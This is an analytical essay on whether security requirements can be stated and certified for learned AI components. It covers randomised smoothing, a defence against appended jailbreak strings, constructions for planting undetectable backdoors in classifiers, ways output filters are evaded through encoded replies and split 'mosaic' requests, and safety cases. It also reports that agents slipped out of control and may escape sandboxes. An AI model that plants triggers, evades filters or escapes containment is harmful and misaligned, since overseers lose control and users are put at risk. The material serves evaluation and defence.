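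A court may examine OpenAI's claims before any evaluation laboratory does. California sued the company on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI used a "flawed and exploitable testing environment", misled the public about its security, and lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI told CBS News that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major lab has identified (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). A public Security Target would have given the court an exact claim to compare with events and let outsiders challenge the assumption about the package service before July.

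## Which security requirements can and cannot be stated for a learned component

A laboratory can check whether a test environment has a route to the internet without knowing anything about the model inside. It is much less clear what the laboratory should require of the model itself or of a learned filter. Patel considers it unclear what a functional requirement for a classifier should specify, or what test an evaluator should run. An evaluator can check a list of cipher suites entry by entry, but a classifier has no such list, and people discover its typical failures rather than specify them. Patel also points out that the prescribed tests cover one requirement at a time, so combinations go untested. In ordinary text, almost everything depends on how words combine, since a harmless word can complete a harmful request.

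In his ICCC abstract, Nielson, who proposed the mediator strategy, argues instead that randomness makes the usual methods for design documents and tests difficult, if not impossible, to apply.

There is a good case that determinism does not decide which security requirements can be stated for a learned component. An evaluator still wouldn't know which replies are right if the randomness were removed, and laboratories already certify phones whose face recognition may accept the owner at noon but not at dusk.

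Those phones also count against Patel's explanation. A face matcher is a classifier, and nobody can list all the faces it will be shown. BIO-iTC could still write a requirement for it because the right answer doesn't depend on the matcher, and a tester can easily obtain that answer thousands of times. Patel's doubt is therefore too broad as worded. It holds for classifiers whose right answers are a matter of judgement, and for those whose inputs an attacker can choose freely.

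### Four kinds of requirement

The requirements in the earlier examples fall into four kinds, according to what they are about.

| Subject of the requirement | Example | Evidence an evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|
| The component as a file or process | The server runs only filter weights that the developer signed | An attempt to load an altered file; records of who trained the filter, and on what |
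| Error rates on a defined distribution of inputs | The filter misses at most 0.1% of plainly worded harmful requests from a named source | A random sample, right answers from outside the filter, and a confidence bound |
| A mathematically defined set of inputs | No change to a picture smaller than a given distance alters its label | A proof, or a calculation for each picture |
| Meaning or intent | The model doesn't obey injected instructions; the filter has no hidden trigger | A definition that evaluators can apply, and then a method for applying it |

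Requirements about files are the easiest, because an evaluator can treat the weights like any other protected data. Requirements about the training process are a little harder. If a developer claims to have trained a filter only on certain files, the laboratory can't confirm this by repeating the training, since a second run usually produces different weights. It has to rely on the developer's records and inspect how the developer keeps them, which the life-cycle class already covers.

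The same wording can express different kinds of claim. "The filter blocks requests for help with chemical weapons" is a claim about meaning, but it becomes a claim about rates once the vendor adds a file of labelled requests and a maximum error rate. A buyer who reads only that sentence will think the certificate covers more than it does.

### Three senses of "cannot be stated"

People who say a requirement can't be stated for a learned component may mean any of three things, and each stops an evaluation at a different point.

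| The difficulty | Example | Where the evaluation stops |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody agrees on a condition that separates right from wrong behaviour | The model ignores injected instructions | Interface specification (ADV_FSP) |
| The condition is exact, but nobody can check it | Nobody planted a trigger in the weights | Design and implementation (ADV_TDS, ADV_IMP) |
| Evaluators can check the condition only by sampling | The filter misses at most 0.1% of harmful requests | The claim can pass testing (ATE), but vulnerability analysis (AVA_VAN) has to deal with inputs that an attacker chooses |

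The vendor of the illustrative inference server could write the requirement if it could state the condition under which the model should follow an instruction inside a document. The interface specification has to describe each security interface precisely enough for an evaluator to compare it with the claims. The vendor can't be that precise about these instructions, because the accountant wants the model to follow some of them and not others.

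Agreement is easier to reach when the product has a narrower use. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, a catalogue by Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues (2023), notes that quality criteria depend heavily on the application, so a system that analyses job applications needs different criteria from one that inspects car bodies. A product that only compared bank details could have the exact requirement that it answer yes only if the two account numbers match digit for digit. But ordinary code can make that comparison, so the vendor would not need a model for it. The best candidates for certification are tasks like face recognition, where testers know the right answer but nobody can write a rule for finding it.

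Evaluators of ordinary products already face conditions that are exact but impossible to check. For example, a profile may require a device to destroy an encryption key once the key is no longer needed. Patel explains that flash memory spreads its writes over many cells, so the software can report that it has overwritten the key while a copy survives elsewhere on the chip. The vendor then has to prove that no copy exists, on hardware not designed to support such a proof. The community responsible for the profile has revised this requirement more than once.

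When a requirement is about refusal, sampling does not show whether the component refused for the right reason. Patel says that a device that rejects a faulty digital certificate for an unrelated reason has not passed the test. An ordinary device can log its reason. A learned filter that refuses a question about nerve agents may have detected the danger, or it may have reacted to one chemical name from its training data. Both refusals look the same in the results, but in the second case the filter will miss the next question that avoids the name.

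### A guarantee for every input within a distance

For some sets of inputs, a vendor can prove a claim about a neural network without testing every input in the set. The best-known method is randomised smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter analysed in 2019. For example, to label a photograph x, the system makes many copies and adds random noise to every pixel value of each copy, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A classifier then labels each copy, and the system returns the most common label.

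Let p_A be a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and p_B an upper bound on the probability for the runner-up. The system's answer is then the same for every photograph within a distance R of x, where

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.999) ≈ 3.09. The distance is Euclidean, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. With only two labels, p_B = 1 − p_A and the formula becomes R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A).

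The guarantee holds because a small change to the photograph moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only a little, and the old and new clouds largely overlap. In the worst case, the classifier's boundary is a flat surface at right angles to the attacker's change. If he moves the photograph by a distance r, the probability of the original label falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ)

This stays above one half as long as r is less than σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A). The argument does not depend on the classifier's inner workings, so it applies to a network of any size, including one from a maker the evaluators distrust.

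Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5, and 3,000 noisy copies all get the same label. The 3/n bound then gives a p_A of at least 0.999 with 95% confidence, so R is 0.5 × 3.09, or about 1.55. The bound is more trustworthy here than for a text filter because the system generates the noise, so its samples are known to come from the right distribution. R grows slowly with the number of samples, and raising it to 2.0 would take about 95,000 copies of each photograph.

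A guarantee that holds up to a distance of 1.55 covers only very small changes to a photograph. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and changing every one by a single step of brightness out of 255 moves the photograph by about 1.52, just within the guarantee. Turning one black pixel white moves it by 1.73, which is outside the guarantee. A sticker on a road sign and a slight rotation of most pictures are also outside it.

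Published results on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, mostly use smaller distances. In 2019 Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter's system labelled 49% of the test pictures correctly with a guarantee that no change smaller than 0.5 could alter the label. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71% in 2022 by using a second model to remove much of the noise before classification. Because these are rates on a defined collection, a Security Target that used the method would claim that, for at least a given share of pictures from a named source, the label is right and no change smaller than 0.5 can alter it. For a single picture, the method guarantees only that the label is stable, and the label may be wrong.

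Text has no equally natural distance. Deleting the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while translating the sentence into French changes every word and keeps the meaning. Sets of texts can still be defined exactly. In 2023 Aounon Kumar and colleagues described a method for handling requests to which an attacker has appended a string of nonsense to get them past the filter. Ordinary code around the filter submits the full text, then the text with the last token removed, then with the last two removed, and so on up to a limit such as twenty. It refuses the request if the filter flags any of these 21 versions. If the filter flags the original request, the code will also refuse that request with up to twenty tokens added at the end, because one of the versions it submits is the original request.

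An evaluator can confirm this for infinitely many requests by reading the code, without testing the filter. Honest users may be refused more often, however, because each request now has 21 chances to trigger a false alarm. If the filter wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless texts at every length, the refusal rate could rise to as much as 2.1%. The method also becomes impractical if the attacker can put the twenty tokens anywhere. For a request of 100 tokens, the code would have to try about 3 × 10²² ways of removing twenty tokens from 120.

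In vulnerability analysis, evaluators would accept such a proof and look for attacks outside the set of inputs it covers. Rephrasing a request in code words is one such attack, and it would receive the same attack potential score with or without the proof.

### A trigger that no evaluator can find

A buyer may also want to know that nobody has hidden a trigger in the weights. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank tests the classifier on its own records and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it tell any applicant how to change a few digits of the requested amount so that the classifier approves the loan.

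"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" defines such a backdoor by comparing two training procedures. The honest procedure produces a classifier h, which answers 1 or −1. The dishonest procedure produces a classifier h′ and a secret key. Anyone with the key can turn an input x into a nearby input x′ for which h′(x′) = −h′(x). The backdoor is undetectable if no algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the size of the classifier can tell h′ from h.

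An evaluator's access to a classifier limits what she can test. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a dishonest trainer can use digital signatures to put a backdoor into any classifier, and that an evaluator who can only submit inputs and see the outputs can't feasibly detect it. The altered classifier checks whether certain low-order digits of the input form a valid signature on the rest. If they do, it gives the output the attacker wants. Otherwise it behaves like the original. Without the signing key, finding even one input on which the two classifiers differ is as hard as forging a signature. Seeing inputs that trigger the backdoor doesn't help her find others, because a signature for one input doesn't work for another.

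An evaluator who read the code of that classifier might notice the signature check. For simpler learning methods, Goldwasser and colleagues prove the stronger result that even somebody with the complete network and the training data can't find the backdoor. Their main example is a method that computes many features of the form cos(2π(ω·x + b)), where ω and b are random, and learns how much weight to give each one. The dishonest trainer follows the procedure faithfully but draws each ω from a distribution that only looks random. For a secret vector k, ω·k always comes out close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to any input moves every cosine by half a period:

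cos(2π(ω·(x + k) + b)) ≈ −cos(2π(ω·x + b))

All the features change sign together, so the decision does too.

The proof assumes that the Continuous Learning With Errors problem is hard, which follows if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard in the worst case. Cryptographers build encryption on lattice problems, so a laboratory that dismissed this assumption would also have to doubt some of the cryptography it certifies. A similar construction for networks with one hidden layer assumes that another statistical problem, sparse PCA, is hard. However, the stronger result covers only these two simple kinds of model. It doesn't show that someone can hide a trigger in a large language model from every possible inspection, but it also gives no reason to expect an inspection to succeed.

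An evaluator who studies only the model file may be unable to verify the requirement "has no hidden trigger". An honestly trained classifier usually has adversarial examples too, but with a backdoored one, somebody holds a key that produces them on demand. The difference lies in how the file was made and what its maker knows, so the file itself may contain no evidence of it. Neither reading the weights at EAL4 nor more testing would help.

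The requirement can instead cover the training process. The buyer could supply the random numbers for training, or a group of servers, at least one of them honest, could generate them together. The trainer would then have to prove that it ran the agreed procedure with those numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues note that such proofs take far more work than the training itself. The proofs also suit a buyer who rents only computing power. A company that buys a model from a developer also relies on the developer's choice of data and method, and there is no standard procedure to check those choices against.

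The buyer could also try to disable the trigger without finding it. One way is to train the classifier a little further, but Goldwasser and colleagues show that the signature-based backdoor can survive this. Another is to add noise to each input, as in randomised smoothing. This works if the buyer knows how large the attacker's alterations can be, but a trainer who knows how much noise the buyer will add can prepare a trigger that needs a larger alteration.

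In 2024 Alkis Kalavasis and colleagues extended undetectable backdoors to a much wider range of neural networks, provided the maker delivers the networks in a cryptographically scrambled form. In the same year Goldwasser and other colleagues showed how to remove some backdoors without detecting them when the true answers follow a simple mathematical pattern, such as a linear function. A user can then query the classifier at random points and use those answers to calculate the one at the point of interest. This method does not apply to judging job applications or answering chemistry questions, because the correct answers follow no such pattern.

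Until somebody finds a more general remedy, the Security Target for a purchased model needs the assumption that its developer planted no trigger. This is similar to the assumption already made for the illustrative server, that the developer signs the right file, but nobody can confirm afterwards that no trigger was planted.

### Why filters can't fully judge meaning

A filter that screens replies by their meaning has mathematical limits even if everyone agrees on what it should block. In 2023 David Glukhov and colleagues gave three arguments for this.

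The oldest part of their case comes from the theory of computation. If a model may write programs, the filter has to decide whether a program does something forbidden when it runs. Rice's theorem, from the 1950s, shows that no algorithm can decide this correctly for all programs, unless every program has the forbidden behaviour or none does.

That result settles little by itself, because it applies equally to firewalls and operating systems, which laboratories routinely certify. Engineers get around it by writing programs simple enough to analyse. A filter can likewise reject every program it can't analyse, though it will then reject many harmless ones too.

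Encoded replies pose a harder problem for output filters. Suppose a user asks the model to reply in a reversible code that the user specifies. For any forbidden text and any harmless text of the same length, some such code turns the forbidden text into the harmless one. If the code shifts each letter of the message by its own secret amount, for instance, the reply "HELLO" could stand for any five-letter word. A filter that sees only the reply must therefore either block harmless texts along with the forbidden ones or risk letting a forbidden one through.

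The filter works better if it reads the whole conversation, because the user has to tell the model which code to use. Anthropic's measurements with difficult science questions also showed that models make more mistakes when they use a code. The argument therefore rules out a perfect guarantee for filters that look at replies alone, but it doesn't predict how often a good filter will fail. Models that handle codes better will make the problem worse.

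Glukhov and colleagues' third argument concerns what they call mosaic prompts, in which a user splits a forbidden task into permitted parts, asks about them in separate conversations or from separate accounts, and combines the answers. Each reply may comply with any reasonable rule about individual replies. To prevent this, a requirement would have to cover the combination of all the replies with everything the user already knows, and nobody can write that into an interface specification. A vendor can still require the gateway to link accounts or limit requests on sensitive subjects, which slows the user down and gives evaluators something to test.

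### Arguments that carry probabilities

Safety cases are another way to handle requirements that a laboratory can't test decisively. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes them as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. According to the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), a safety case for AI needs a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument that connects the evidence to the claim.

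The argument in a Security Target only traces each threat to objectives that counter it, whereas a safety case can use probabilities. Suppose a developer estimates that an agent has at most a 10% chance of escaping its sandbox during a training run, and that the monitoring has at most a 5% chance of failing to stop an escaped agent in time. If the two failures are independent, the chance of an uncontrolled escape is at most 0.5%. If one flaw could disable both the sandbox and the monitoring, the chance could be as high as 5%. Much of the work in writing the safety case is arguing which figure is closer to the truth.

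*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) shows how such an argument can accommodate a model that is only mostly reliable. It proposes training an agent to be honest through debate, and rests the case on four claims: the agent has become good at debate, good debating implies that it is mostly honest, it won't become much less honest during deployment, and the deployment can tolerate some errors. The last claim is like the online shop's decision that it could afford to lose 2,000 dollars a day. In a Security Target it would probably be an untested assumption, but in a safety case someone has to argue for it.

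In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers complete structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only this kind of training, not deployment. They do include attacking every service that a model could touch during training, which would have drawn attention to the package service before July.

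卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news account of the guidelines, describes an internal review in which someone from another team looks for holes in the training team's argument and writes a dissent, which the training team has to answer. A Common Criteria evaluation has no equivalent of this dissent. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each of them can veto the training run.

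| | Common Criteria certificate | Safety case under OpenAI's guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Where the claims come from | A standard catalogue, or an extension in the same style | The developer, within the topics the guidelines list |
| Who judges the evidence | An accredited laboratory, then a national scheme | A colleague who writes the dissent, senior leaders, internal oversight bodies and auditors |
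| The surroundings | Assumed | Part of the argument |
| What the public sees | The Security Target and a certification report | The findings after a serious incident |

A safety case suits requirements about meaning and intent because it gives the developer more freedom. For example, the developer can present several weak pieces of evidence that a model doesn't deceive its users and say how much weight each deserves. A safety case could also address one of Patel's complaints about certificates, which is that an evaluation produces detailed knowledge of where the testing was thorough and where it was thin, but the certificate reduces this to a single bit, "certified".

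Without a catalogue, however, two developers can use the same name for different claims. One may claim that its agents can't reach the internet, the other that they rarely try to, and readers have no common wording for comparing the two. A catalogue also reminds people of functions they might forget, such as protecting the audit records. But it doesn't supply a complete list of threats, and neither do the guidelines. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, praises OpenAI's list but worries that it relies on enumerating risks. He doubts that following all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

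The lack of an outside evaluator seems to be the greater loss. In the nuclear industry, a regulator can reject an operator's safety case, but under OpenAI's guidelines, the people with vetoes work for the company that wants to train the model. The vendor pays a Common Criteria laboratory, but the laboratory can lose its accreditation. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. It adds that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee these decisions, which leaves open how often it does.

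Outsiders have found problems that OpenAI's own checks left in place or introduced. Singh, in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, reports that OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October after tightening its security. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research announced that they had found several new vulnerabilities in its internal system. An argument that assumed the containment was sound would then have needed revision.

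In its sketches of safety cases, Anthropic says that a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety is probably infeasible and that a case should ideally put a bound on the probability of catastrophe. Showing by testing alone that this probability is at most one in 10,000 for each training run would take about 30,000 comparable runs without a catastrophe. No developer has that many, so the bound has to come from a model of how things go wrong and from experts' judgement, whereas the error rate of a fingerprint sensor can be measured by testing.

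*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that a system poses no unacceptable risk, so somebody must decide what is acceptable. OpenAI wants international standards to settle part of this, and BusinessToday's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes its hope that they can create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence". Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz. That body could write the missing catalogue, but its members would again be the developers whose arguments it would help to judge.

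On 1 December the leaders of OpenAI proposed that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass an agreed limit on capability. They would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A limit on perplexity is easy to state because it is an exact number, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that values from different laboratories are hard to compare. Outsiders also can't verify the values OpenAI has published, which come from its internal code, so for now only the developer could check whether its model had passed the limit.
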